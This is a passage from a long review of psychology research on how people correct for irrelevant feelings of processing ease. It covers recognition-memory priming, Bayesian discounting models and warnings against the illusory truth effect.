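Experiments on recognition memory offer a cleaner comparison because the same people judge items with and without the irrelevant source of ease. In a study by Jacoby and Whitehouse (1989), participants studied a list of words and later tried to pick them out from a list that also included new words. Just before each test word, the experimenters showed a prime, which was either the same word ("duck" before "duck") or a different one ("ring" before "duck"). A matching prime makes the test word easier to read.

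When the prime appeared too briefly for participants to notice, a matching prime made them more likely to say they had studied a word that was new. They seem to have taken the ease of reading the word as a sign that they remembered it. When they could see the prime, a match made them less likely to say they had studied a new word. This reversal, unlike the one in the music experiment, can be compared with a baseline, which is how often participants claimed to remember new words that followed an unrelated prime and so lacked the extra ease. Visible matching primes lowered the rate below that baseline.

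But when a prime is visible, people can pay attention to it as well as be aware of it. Joordens and Merikle, Gellatly and colleagues, and Higham and Vokey all asked whether awareness or attention causes the reversal. An experiment by Bernstein (2005), in *Making Sense of Memory*, suggests that awareness is not enough to cause it.

Bernstein had 72 students read a list of words aloud and then tested their memory of the words. Each test word appeared as a possible answer to a trivia question, so "cheetah" might follow "fastest animal". Before the test word, a prime appeared for a fifth of a second, long enough to read, and Bernstein told the students to remember it. The prime came between the question and the test word for half of the students, and before the question for the other half.

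The reversal appeared when the prime came right before the test word. Students said they had studied about 13% of the new words after a matching prime and 16% after an unrelated one. When the question came between the prime and the test word, the matching prime made no difference to answers about new words and hardly any to answers about studied ones. Both groups could read the prime, so awareness of it alone cannot explain why only one group over-corrected.

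Bernstein suggests that the question partly hid the source of the ease. On this account, students in the second group attributed some of the ease to the prime and some to the question, and so discounted it by about the right amount. Alternatively, the prime may no longer have made the test word much easier to read by the time they had read the question, leaving them little to discount. The experiment did not measure how easy the words were to read.

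The students who over-corrected made fewer false claims after a matching prime, but they also recognised fewer of the words they had studied, about 68% compared with 73% after an unrelated prime. They had become more reluctant to call a word old without getting better at telling studied words from new ones.

### Known causes that people do not discount

Bernstein then showed another 32 students the same sequence of primes, trivia questions and possible answers, but asked them whether each answer was correct instead of whether they had studied the word. Before running the experiments, Bernstein had noted that if people discount any ease whose source they can see, a matching prime should make them more sceptical of the answer.

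The opposite happened. Students accepted about 33% of the wrong answers after a matching prime and 27% after an unrelated one, compared with about 83% and 81% of the correct answers. This time it did not matter whether the prime came before or after the question.

The sample is small, but the results of the two experiments differ fairly clearly. Overall, a matching prime lowered claims to have studied a word by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.0) and raised claims that an answer was true by 3.8 points (1.1 to 6.5).

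People discount the prime in the memory test but not in the trivia task because the memory test requires them to judge where a word's familiarity comes from. Someone who has just seen "cheetah" on the screen has good reason to doubt that its familiarity comes from the study list. Bernstein argues that people can answer a trivia question about animals without working out why "cheetah" feels familiar, and that they pay more attention to how the prime fits the question.

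The prime's content may also have affected the students' answers. Someone who reads "fastest animal" and then sees "cheetah" has a candidate answer before thinking of one, and may stop looking for others. Some students may even have taken the prime as a hint, because they had no way of knowing that a matching prime was no more likely to come before a correct answer than before a wrong one. If either explanation is right, the experiment is weaker evidence about ease than it seems. It still shows that a thought can influence people's beliefs even when they can see exactly where it came from.

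Foreign accents may be a similar case outside the laboratory. Lev-Ari and Keysar reported in 2010 that people judged trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" less likely to be true when they heard them in a foreign accent. The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading out statements that a native speaker had supplied, so the accent had no bearing on their truth. Listeners did not discount the difficulty the accent caused, even though a heavy accent is obvious.

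When Lev-Ari and Keysar drew listeners' attention to the difficulty of understanding accented speech, the listeners corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones. However, Souza and Markman found no effect of accent on judgments of truth in 2013, so it is unclear whether there is a reliable effect to correct.

### What counts as obvious

The awkward font in Oppenheimer's fourth experiment is the most puzzling case, because the students should have discounted it. Oppenheimer also printed the instructions and rating scales in that font so that the students wouldn't think the applicant had chosen it. In interviews afterwards, five randomly chosen students confirmed that they had attributed the font to the experimenter. Yet the students still seem to have held it against the applicant, whereas those with the faint copy judged the applicant more favourably.

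The table compares the two kinds of print with Bernstein's primes. The third column shows whether the judgment moved in the direction expected from ease alone.

| What participants could see | What they judged | Effect on the judgment | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward font | Author's intelligence | As ease predicts | 51 |
| Faint toner | Author's intelligence | Reversed | 27 |
| Awkward font | Typicality of an item | As ease predicts | 71 |
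| Faint toner | Typicality of an item | Reversed | 164 |
| Matching word right before the test word | Whether they had studied it | Reversed | 36 |
| Matching word before the question | Whether they had studied it | None | 36 |
| Matching word in either position | Whether an answer was true | As ease predicts | 32 |

The font and toner results may differ because people can notice a feature of a page without blaming it for their difficulty. Most students have tried to read a page printed with low toner and know why it is hard to read, but an odd font may just strike them as odd. If so, a cause has to be a plausible and familiar source of difficulty as well as a visible one. However, the font and toner experiments used different participants and, for the essays, possibly different texts, so nobody has directly compared the two. The toner results are also weak, so the difference may be due to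 chance.

Oppenheimer acknowledges that how obvious a cause has to be is unclear. He writes, citing work then in preparation, that people need a more noticeable cause when they are short of time and a less noticeable one when they are motivated to think hard. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because researchers can explain a lower rating for hard-to-read print by saying the cause was not obvious enough and a higher rating by saying it was. To avoid this circularity, they would need to establish how obvious a cause is before looking at its effect, for instance by asking a separate group of readers what makes the page difficult.

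Research on causal reasoning in general also gives little reason to expect people to discount one cause whenever they see another. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a 1998 review by McClure, who found many studies in which people discounted too little or not at all. Some apparent discounting came from the rating scale. If a scale has "the person" at one end and "the situation" at the other, people can't give more weight to one without giving less to the other. Khemlani and Oppenheimer still think that discounting is pervasive, and give the example of authors who blame a bad review on the reviewer's attachment to a rival theory. The example also shows how motives can affect discounting, since the authors have good reason to prefer that explanation.

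Several features might make people discount a cause, and the evidence here best supports irrelevance to the question. Bernstein's students saw the same kind of prime in both experiments and discounted it only when they had to say where a word's familiarity came from. Visibility is clearly not enough, since people did not discount the awkward font or the primes in the trivia task. The toner results are too weak to show whether a cause must also be a familiar source of difficulty.

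Timing probably matters too. The visible prime reversed memory judgments only when it came right before the test word. Menon and Raghubir likewise found that an explanation did not work if it came after people had felt the ease. The two findings differ slightly, since Bernstein's students saw the prime before the test word in both conditions. But in each study, people discounted the ease only when they had its cause in mind as they felt it.

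## What sets the direction and size of the correction

Noticing an irrelevant cause of ease can prompt people to correct for it, but they still have to decide which way to adjust and by how much. Wilson and Brekke (1994) reviewed research on mental contamination, their term for unwanted judgments caused by unconscious or uncontrollable mental processes. They argued that people can correct such judgments only if they are aware of the influence, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

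A teacher won't correct for neat handwriting if they don't suspect that it affects their marks, or if they suspect it but don't care. A teacher who cares but misjudges the size of the effect will take off too little or too much. Even a teacher who knows the exact size may fail to correct for it, because they can easily subtract a point from a mark but can't simply decide to find an argument less convincing.

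Wilson and Brekke surveyed studies that warned people about a bias in advance or drew their attention to it. In the passage quoted by Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), awareness removed the bias in some studies and led people to adjust too little in others. Reversals with visible primes suggest that people can also adjust too much, and reversals with faint toner provide weaker evidence of this. These results are compatible if awareness only prompts a correction and something else determines its size.

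Suppose an irrelevant source shifts a judgment by $b$ and the person subtracts $c$ to correct for it. The remaining error is $b-c$, so the correction helps only if $c$ lies between 0 and $2b$. For example, if neat handwriting adds one point to a mark, a teacher who takes off a point and a half ends up closer to the right mark than one who does nothing, but a teacher who takes off three points ends up further away.

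People also differ in how much they correct. Suppose neatness adds one point to an essay's mark, and half of a school's teachers take nothing off neat essays while the other half take off two points. The average mark is then right, but each neat essay is marked one point too high or too low. Researchers who compared only group averages would conclude that the teachers had discounted accurately.

### Correcting by a theory of the bias

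Teachers can rarely check how much handwriting affected their marking, because they don't know what mark they would have given a typed copy. According to the flexible correction model, which the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, people rely on their own theory of how something like handwriting affects judgment. They use this theory to estimate which way their judgment was biased and by how much, then adjust in the opposite direction.

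Psychologists had often assumed that correction always pushes a judgment away from what the person had just been thinking about. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) distinguish assimilation, in which a judgment moves towards recently activated information, from contrast, in which it moves away. In an experiment by Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh, described in Huber's *Perception and Preference in Short-term Word Priming* (2000), participants made sentences from synonyms of either "persistent" or "stubborn", then chose a one-word label for a person described in neutral terms. Participants who could not remember their sentences tended to choose a label similar to the words they had used, while those who could remember them tended to choose the opposite label.

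Assimilation seems to be the default here, and contrast seems to result from correcting for it. But the experimenters did not control who remembered the sentences, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned whether assimilation is always the default. An average essay may look worse than it is when the teacher has just read a brilliant one, and this contrast effect occurs without any correction. A teacher who knows this should raise the average essay's mark, moving it towards that of the brilliant essay.

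People who are wrong about the direction of a bias increase the error when they correct for it. Suppose the average essay deserves a 6 but gets a 5 because it came after the brilliant one. A teacher who thinks the brilliant essay raised the mark will lower it again, to 4. People can also correct for a bias that does not exist. If Aktepe and Heck are right to doubt the colour effect, readers who have heard of it and therefore distrust clearly printed claims are creating a bias against such claims.

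Under this model, the attribution experiments could have another explanation, because people can correct a judgment based on a theory about what biases it, without having felt any ease or difficulty. The students who read the faint essay may simply have thought that bad print hurts an applicant's chances and added some credit to make up for it. This would also fit Weingarten and Hutchinson's meta-analysis, where people who were given another cause for the ease seemed to keep relying on ease, while something else, possibly a correction based on a theory, reversed their judgments.

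The model's flexibility also makes it hard to test, since almost any result fits some theory participants might have held. To use it for prediction, researchers have to ask people what they think the bias is before measuring how they correct for it.

### Discounting in proportion to the rival source

Huber's thesis shows exactly how much someone doing a simple task should discount evidence that may have come from an irrelevant source. It uses ROUSE ("responding optimally with unknown sources of evidence"), a model that Huber, Shiffrin, Lyle and Ruys published in 2001.

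In the task, a word flashes on a screen too briefly to read clearly, and the person then chooses which of two words it was. Other words, called primes, appear just before the flash, and sometimes one of them is also one of the two choices. Suppose the choices are TOWN and SEAM, and the person seems to have seen an initial T. That is good evidence for TOWN, unless a prime also began with T, since the impression may then have come from the prime.

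The model treats each word as a set of features, such as letters, which are either active or inactive when the person chooses. The flash activates each feature of the flashed word with probability $\beta$, and visual noise activates any feature with probability $\gamma$. A prime activates the features it shares with a choice word with probability $\alpha$. The person knows which features were in the primes, but not what activated a given feature, and must use an estimate of $\alpha$, written $\alpha'$.

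By Bayes' theorem, an active feature should multiply the odds that its word was the one flashed by the probability that the feature would be active if the word had been flashed, divided by the probability that it would be active if it had not. When no prime contained the feature, this comes to

$$\frac{1-(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)}{\gamma}$$

and when a prime did contain it, to

$$\frac{1-(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)(1-\alpha')}{1-(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha')}$$

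Each product is the probability that all its sources failed to activate the feature, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one succeeded. With noise at 0.02 and the flash at 0.05, an active feature that no prime could have activated multiplies the odds by 0.069/0.02, or 3.45. If the person estimates the prime's strength at 0.1, the multiplier falls to 0.1621/0.118, or 1.37, and at an estimate of 0.3 it falls to 1.11. An inactive feature counts slightly against its word, multiplying the odds by 0.95 whatever the primes were.

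Suppose that TOWN was one of the primes and SEAM was not, and the prime's true strength is 0.1. Each word has 20 features, as in Huber's simulations, and three of TOWN's features are active but only one of SEAM's. The odds for TOWN over SEAM are the cube of the multiplier for a primed feature, times $0.95^{17}$, divided by $3.45\times0.95^{19}$. The table shows how these odds depend on the person's estimate of the prime's strength.

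| Estimated strength of the prime | Multiplier for each active feature of TOWN | Which word the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discounting) | 3.45 | TOWN, by 13 to 1 |
| 0.05 (too low) | 1.67 | TOWN, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 1.37 | SEAM, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.3 (too high) | 1.11 | SEAM, by 2.3 to 1 |

The person sees the same thing in every row. Someone who underestimates the prime's influence picks the repeated word when the evidence slightly favours the other word, and someone who overestimates it is too confident that the repeated word is wrong.

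Huber's simulations with the same settings show the pattern over many trials. The results are average log-odds in favour of the correct word, where zero means evenly balanced evidence. With the estimate at 0.05, the average was 1.33 when the correct word had been a prime and 0.43 when the wrong word had been. With the estimate at 0.3, the averages were −0.02 and 1.41, so the repeated word was at a disadvantage.

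The multiplier for an active feature never falls below 1, however high the estimate, so even someone who discounts far too much does not treat a sign of TOWN as evidence against TOWN. The bias arises because the flash may also have activated some of TOWN's features, and the person gives that genuine evidence almost no weight while giving SEAM's features full weight. A teacher could make the same mistake by ignoring clarity in neat essays, because it might be due to the handwriting, while rewarding it in messy ones, even without marking down neat handwriting itself.

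### How people weighed the primes

Huber tested this on two groups of just over 50 students. Two primes appeared for half a second before each flash, which lasted about a twentieth of a second on average. Huber told the passive group that the primes were just a warning to get ready. The active group first had to judge whether the primes matched (both animate or both inanimate), which took about three seconds. The table shows how often students picked the correct word.

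| Which choice had also been a prime | Passive group | Active group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69% | 76% |
| The correct word | 77% | 72% |
| The wrong word | 57% | 78% |
| Both | 63% | 65% |

The passive group tended to choose repeated words, which helped when the repeated word was correct and hurt when it was wrong. The active group had a slight tendency to avoid them. Neither tendency was useful, because repeated words were equally likely to be right or wrong. Feedback after every trial did not remove either bias, although 120 trials may have been too few for students to learn from it.

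The change between the groups is large, and active processing clearly removed the preference for repeated words. It may also have reversed that preference, but the evidence that active students had a bias against repeated words is weaker. The difference between 72% and 78% is significant, with a two-tailed p-value of about .04. A second experiment, with questions about parts of speech instead, found a smaller difference in the same direction (72% versus 77%) that was not significant.

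Weidemann, Huber and Shiffrin, in *Confusion and Compensation in Visual Perception*, also found that a strong preference for the repeated word after brief primes reversed after long ones. But the preference returned when a long prime briefly appeared again. Longer exposure to a source therefore does not always lead people to discount it more.

The model fits Huber's results if passive students underestimated the primes' strength and active students overestimated it. In the best fit, the passive group estimated the prime's strength at 0.054 when it was actually 0.073, and the active group estimated it at 0.152 when it was actually 0.085. But Huber chose these values to fit the accuracy data, so they are not independent evidence that students misjudged the primes. In a fit to a later experiment, the active group's estimate was 0.999, but values close to the prime's actual strength fitted almost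 as well.

The model's predictions are a better test. When both choices had been primes, neither should have had an advantage, yet accuracy fell in both groups. The model predicts this because a prime activates features at random, so it may favour the wrong word on any one trial. It also predicts that this loss will be the same however much people discount. If that is right, even perfect discounting removes only the bias and leaves the noise. This gives the teacher a reason to type out the essays rather than estimate the handwriting's effect.

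Huber, Shiffrin and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Source Confusion and Discounting in Short-Term Priming 2*, tested the model's prediction for extremely short flashes, which usually activate nothing. If SEAM had no active features in the example above, TOWN would win at any level of discounting, because its own features would still count slightly in its favour. The preference for primed words should therefore return even in students who process the primes actively. It did, and it also returned when the primes were only slightly similar to the choices, as the model predicted.

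Ratcliff and McKoon proposed a rival model in which discounting is all or nothing, so people sometimes reject a primed word outright. Their model can also fit the original data, but only after the fact, and it did not predict these new results. The Bayesian model therefore has better support, although people may not be doing anything like its calculation.

The model also describes decisions about words seen for a fraction of a second. Huber notes that theories of correction in social judgment tend to describe much more explicit and sweeping adjustments. But awareness seems to matter in both cases. Huber and colleagues report that people discounted words more strongly when they correctly recognised them as primes.

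### Learning that ease means "false"

People can also keep treating ease as informative but change what they take it to mean. Unkelbach (2004), in *The Interpretation of Cognitive Feelings*, argues that ease, unlike anger or sadness, has no built-in meaning. One piece of evidence is an experiment by Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard in which words that were easier to see seemed more familiar, while words participants had already seen looked clearer.

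If people learn how to interpret ease of processing, training should be able to change that interpretation. *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (Unkelbach, 2006) tested this in two recognition memory experiments. One varied how easy items were to process through colour contrast, and the other through mental rotation. During training, the correct answer tended to be "old" for difficult items and "new" for easy ones. In the later recognition test, participants were more likely to call difficult items old, the reverse of the usual pattern.

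Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, did the same with judgments of truth. In one experiment, participants first learned to associate high colour contrast with false statements and low contrast with true ones. The test then varied repetition instead of contrast, and participants judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones. They had apparently learned to associate ease of processing in general with falsehood, since a rule about colour would not apply to repetition.

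This transfer has limits. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a later study by Silva and colleagues that used the same training but varied both contrast and repetition in the test. Participants applied the reversed rule to contrast but still took repetition as a sign of truth. They may generalise from one kind of ease to another only when the kind they were trained on is missing. The training might therefore have little effect outside the laboratory, where several sources of ease usually occur together.

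A learned reversal can look like over-correction, because easy statements get lower truth ratings in both cases. But a learned reversal can be accurate, unlike over-correction, which is always an error. If most easy statements in a setting are false, ease is a valid cue that a statement is false. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how ease was related to truth in the participants' experience, as well as how the participants answered.

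The training studies also bear on how automatically people use ease. Menon and Raghubir concluded that ease enters judgments automatically. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl used a statistical model to separate two steps, and concluded that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that people do not automatically interpret and use this ease. In their second experiment, participants changed how they interpreted ease according to how well it predicted truth. Both conclusions may be right if people apply an existing interpretation without effort but can also replace it with a new one.

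According to Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), people usually take ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two go together. In interpretation, the last step of Unkelbach and Greifeneder's three-step model, people may therefore rely on a theory about what ease means or on their experience of how well it predicts the answer. Telling someone about a bias gives them a new theory but doesn't change their past experience. Feedback changes the experience directly, which may be why it produced such clear reversals.

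### Matching the source of ease to the question

Schwarz argued that different sources of ease produce similar feelings and so should have similar effects. But people would need to discount less if they could tell the sources apart and use only the relevant one. Vogel and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking two kinds of question about statements that varied in two sources of ease. They varied how easy the statements were to understand by repeating their content, and how easy they were to see by changing the contrast between text and background. They paraphrased the repeated statements, such as one that Gulliver's second voyage took him to Brobdingnag, to avoid repeating their look along with their content.

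In the first experiment, 264 online participants rated either how true statements were or how pretty they looked. They knew the question in advance, so those judging prettiness may not have read the statements. The second experiment, with 102 participants, prevented this by showing each statement for five seconds and revealing the question only after the statement had disappeared. The table shows how much each source of ease raised ratings on a six-point scale.

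| Source of ease | Effect on truth ratings | Effect on prettiness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated content, first experiment | 0.43 | None detected |
| High contrast, first experiment | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Repeated content, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| High contrast, second experiment | 0.24 | 1.28 |

Repetition mainly affected judgments of truth, and contrast mainly affected judgments of prettiness. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people distinguish between kinds of ease and rely mostly on the kind that suits the question. One source of ease being stronger overall cannot explain these results, since each had the larger effect on one of the judgments.

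The prettiness results can be explained without ease, however. Vogel and colleagues used random colour combinations, and people may dislike the look of pale text on a pale background. Repetition could likewise work through memory of the earlier statement rather than ease. The experiments clearly show that different features matter for different questions, but not that people compare two feelings of ease and choose between them.

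Memory experiments provide some support for the idea that people rely more on a source of ease when it seems relevant to the judgment. Lanska and colleagues found that ease of seeing a word had more effect when participants had to recognise the exact word, while ease of understanding it had more effect when they had to say whether it was a synonym of a word they had studied. Whittlesea found that visual clarity did not affect judgments of whether words were related in meaning unless the experimenters told participants that the words' appearance was relevant. An instruction can therefore make people start using a source of ease as well as stop using it.

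Selecting the right source reduces the influence of irrelevant ease but does not remove it. In the second experiment, high contrast still raised truth ratings by 0.24 points, although it had no bearing on truth. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people can avoid an irrelevant cue by not attending to it, but find it hard to suppress once they have processed it. They also suspect that people rely more on a poor cue when they have no better one. If so, experiments that offer only one cue would overstate how much irrelevant ease influences people in everyday life.

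Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018), in *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, point out that most experiments use ambiguous statements, whereas in everyday life people usually have other information as well. When they gave participants explicit advice alongside statements that varied in how easy they were to process, both the advice and the ease influenced judgments of truth.

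An irrelevant feeling can matter less when people also have good advice, even if they give the feeling the same weight. Suppose ease wrongly multiplies someone's odds that a statement is true by 1.5. If the person has no other information and starts at 50%, this raises their belief to 60%. If good advice has already brought them to 95%, it raises their belief to less than 97%. Ease multiplies the odds by the same amount in both cases, but it is much less likely to affect a decision in the second. If the person is evenly torn between two pieces of advice, though, a little ease can still determine which one they follow.

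### What correction costs when ease is informative

Someone who distrusts a valid cue loses information. In the worked example, a primed feature should multiply the odds by 1.37, but overestimating the prime reduces this to 1.11, so the person keeps only about a third of the evidence, measured in log-odds. How much information a correction loses therefore depends on how informative ease was to begin with.

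For repeated statements, ease may be quite informative. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes people's beliefs more accurate, provided that the source is likely to tell the truth but sometimes makes errors. This goes further than Reber and Unkelbach's argument, in which familiarity was useful only because most familiar statements were true. In the model, hearing a claim again is a reason to believe it more than a claim heard once.

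Repetition can rationally raise or lower confidence in an answer, depending on how reliable the source is. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with an independent chance of error each time. Someone who starts with no opinion should be 80% confident in its first answer. If the source later repeats that answer, the odds that it is correct rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. If the source is right only 20% of the time, confidence should be 20% after the first answer and about 6% after the repetition. If it is right half the time, repetition should make no difference.

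The model therefore predicts that the illusory truth effect will weaken or reverse when a source mostly conveys falsehoods. In a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 participants, the effect was substantially smaller when most statements were false than when most were true. In the mostly false condition, most participants showed no effect, and some appeared to believe statements less when they saw them again. The results for response times, reflective thinking and the statements' prior plausibility were also consistent with people adapting to their environment.

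With so many participants, this is much stronger evidence than most attribution experiments provide. It also suggests a different way to reduce misplaced trust in repeated claims, by helping people learn how reliable a source is. They then have a reason to trust repetition less where it is misleading and can keep trusting it elsewhere.

But the experiment does not show that the ordinary illusory truth effect is rational. If everyone adapted perfectly, participants who saw mostly false statements should generally have believed repeated ones *less*, but only some did. The finding that a majority showed no effect is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ratings are noisy. Even if repetition influenced no one, we would expect about half of the participants to rate repeated statements slightly higher and half slightly lower.

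The simple case above also assumes that the source could have made a different error the second time. If a newspaper prints the same sentence twice, or an experimenter shows the same trivia statement twice, the second appearance may add no evidence. Confidence should then stay at 80%, and any increase is an error even though the source is fairly reliable. Similarly, if someone hears a rumour from five friends, it is sensible to believe it more if each friend checked it separately, but to discount most of the extra familiarity if they all heard it from the same person.

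## Warnings about the effect

A warning can be given in a sentence or two, without the experience people need to learn how reliable a source is. Researchers have tried three kinds, which give people different information and so could affect different steps in how ease influences judgment.

Most of this research uses repetition. Participants first read statements in an exposure phase, often while doing an unrelated task such as sorting them by topic. In a test phase, they then judge those statements alongside new ones. The table shows when each kind of warning comes, where it could have an effect, and what the equivalent would be for a teacher marking essays.

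| What people hear | When they hear it | Where it could act | What a teacher might hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the statements are false | Before the exposure phase or before the test phase | Experience, if it changes how people first read a statement, or interpretation, if ease stops seeming like a sign of truth | "Some of these essays contain errors" |
| Repetition makes statements seem true | Before the test phase | Attribution, or the finished judgment | "Neat handwriting makes essays seem clearer" |
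| Ignore a particular feature | Before the judgment | Attribution, or the finished judgment | "Mark the argument, not the handwriting" |

A teacher who is warned about the effect of handwriting learns why a neat essay seems so clear, and can then discount the handwriting's influence. A warning that some essays contain errors doesn't explain this. A teacher told to ignore the handwriting learns what to leave out, but not how it would otherwise affect the mark.

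### Explaining the effect to people

Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, told half of their participants about the illusory truth effect and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, participants sorted statements by topic and judged their truth a week later. Just before judging, the warned group read an instruction to consider whether they had already seen each statement. The effect was less than half as large in the warned group as in the unwarned group, but the difference was not significant. The second experiment had a much larger sample and no delay, and added reminders and questions to check that participants had understood the warning. This time the warning significantly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

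Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no sign of over-correction, although some individuals may still have over-corrected.

*Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion* (Calio, 2019) reports a follow-up that Calio, Nadarevic and Musch published as an article in 2020. In it, 167 students in Düsseldorf sorted 20 trivia statements by topic and then judged 40 statements, half of them repeated, as true or false. Just before judging the statements, 82 of the students read a warning that people tend to accept repeated statements whether or not they are true. They also read that half of the repeated statements and half of the new ones were true, so repetition did not indicate whether a statement was true. They had to answer two questions about the warning correctly before they could continue.

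The unwarned students accepted about 64% of the repeated statements and 54% of the new ones. The warned students accepted 58% and 54%. The warning cut the effect from about 10 percentage points to 4, and both the reduction (p = .028) and the remaining effect (p = .018) were significant.

Only the warned students heard that the ten best scorers would each win 30 euros, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the prize. But the prize makes repetition's remaining influence more striking, because these students had a reason to resist it as well as knowing about the effect and knowing that repetition was uninformative.

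### What the warning changed

A warning might make people rely less on how easily they process a statement, prompt them to search their memory for relevant facts, or make them more reluctant to answer "true" at all. Calio separated these possibilities with a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the end of a branching path and estimates the probability of taking each branch.

In the model, a person who reads a repeated statement answers "true" because it is easy to process with probability $F$. If that does not happen, the person knows the answer with probability $K$ and answers correctly. Someone who neither relies on ease nor knows the answer guesses, and guesses "true" with probability $G$. The probabilities of accepting a repeated statement that is actually true ($P_T$) or actually false ($P_F$) are then

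$$P_T=F+(1-F)\,[K+(1-K)\,G]$$

$$P_F=F+(1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

$F$ is zero for new statements because participants have not read them before. Calio estimated $K$ separately for easy and difficult statements, which he had chosen using answers from an earlier sample.

| Estimated probability | Unwarned students | Warned students |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on ease ($F$) | .22 | .09 |
| Knowing the answer, easy statements ($K$) | .58 | .59 |
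| Knowing the answer, difficult statements ($K$) | .00 | .00 |
| Guessing "true" ($G$) | .55 | .55 |

Only reliance on ease differed significantly between the groups. According to these estimates, an unwarned student accepts an easy false statement 23% of the time when it is new and 40% when it is repeated, compared with 23% and 30% for a warned student.

We would expect this if the warning led students to discount ease, but the model cannot show that they did. It doesn't measure ease, so $F$ reflects anything that makes people accept repeated statements more often. A student who finds a repeated statement convincing but answers "false" to compensate also lowers the estimate of $F$. Some students probably did this, since 23% of the warned students told Calio that they had tried to prevent the effect by treating repeated statements differently, for example by being stricter about accepting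 them.

The others had tried different approaches. 38% said they had relied on knowledge, logic or plausibility, 20% had tried to ignore whether a statement was repeated, and 10% mentioned other methods, such as reading every statement twice. Calio suggests the effect may have persisted partly because there is no obvious way to counter it.

Most warned students (65%) thought they had been rather or very successful, but their answers were not significantly related to how much repetition had influenced them (r = −.14). This does not show that people are bad at judging their own success, because the usual truth effect scores are probably too unreliable to correlate strongly with almost anything. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) found that a person's score in one session barely predicts their score in another.

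### Does a warned person answer more accurately?

The model also implies that relying less on ease makes people more accurate, but only when they know something about the topic. It predicts that unwarned students will judge about 73% of repeated easy statements correctly and warned students about 77%, compared with 79% for new easy statements. For difficult statements, accuracy should be 50% with or without a warning, because a warning would make students reject as many additional true statements as false ones.

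This gain in accuracy depends on the assumption that people consult their knowledge only when they do not rely on ease of processing. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, compare this with a rival model in which repetition affects judgments only when people lack the relevant knowledge and have to guess. If the rival model is right, repetition would not reduce overall accuracy when half the statements are true and half are false, so a warning would have no lost accuracy to restore.

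Calio's results slightly favor the first model, because the warning reduced the effect most for easy false statements, where knowledge could correct the error, and did not appreciably reduce it for difficult ones. But the evidence that the warning's effect depended on the type of statement is weak (p = .040), and each student saw only five repeated statements of each type.

Warnings against other biases may show why knowledge matters. Calio reviews several attempts to reduce hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Telling people about the bias usually did not reduce it. By contrast, Blank and Launay's 2014 meta-analysis covered 25 studies in which experimenters gave people misleading details about an event they had witnessed and later warned them. These warnings cut the influence of the details to less than half, and explaining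 the purpose of the deception removed that influence.

Knowing about an unwanted influence may help only when people have another basis for their answer. A witness who learns that some details were planted can go back to the original memory. But someone who distrusts how easy a trivia statement is to process may have no other way to judge it, and someone who knows how an election turned out cannot easily recover what they would have predicted. Even people who have another basis may still rely partly on the first one. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on retracted information after a detailed warning, but did not stop relying on it.

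### Adding a source and recognising repetition

In everyday life, people can often also judge a claim by who makes it. In *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, Nadarevic and Ziegler showed participants statements in a simulated Twitter feed, from sources that seemed to differ in credibility. Participants used the source's credibility in judging truth, and the warning again reduced the effect of repetition without removing it. But warned participants did not rely on credibility any more than unwarned ones did, so making people distrust one cue does not necessarily make them give more weight to a better one.

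People also have to recognise that a statement is repeated before they can attribute its familiarity to the repetition. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) reason that people who realise why a statement feels familiar may avoid mistaking that familiarity for truth. Avoiding this mistake should become harder over time if people forget where they read a statement but still find it easy to process. Nadarevic and Aßfalg's warning reduced the effect by a similar proportion with no delay and after a week, but the reduction after a week was not significant, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether the warning's benefit fades.

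People who recognise that a statement has been repeated may still be influenced by the repetition, because they can treat it as evidence that the statement is true. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* reports that telling people a statement has been repeated can affect how true they judge it to be, even if they have not seen it before. A warning can address this by stating that repetition is uninformative, as Calio's did.

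### Warning that some statements are false

Researchers often tell participants in truth experiments that some statements are false, just to explain the task. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, suspected that this remark weakens the effect. People rarely get such a warning in everyday life, so if they are right, most experiments underestimate how much repetition matters outside the laboratory.

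Three experiments tested this using trivia claims that an earlier sample had accepted about half the time. Participants read 36 claims for five seconds each, with or without first being told that some or half of them were false. Later they rated the same claims and 36 new ones on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often they put repeated claims than new ones on the "true" side of the scale.

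| Experiment | Delay | No warning | Warning before test only | Warning before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (220 students) | 3 to 6 days | 19 | Not tested | 9 |
| Second (282 online workers) | 20 minutes | 31 | 34 | 12 |
| Third (404 online workers) | 20 minutes | Not tested | 27 | 11 |

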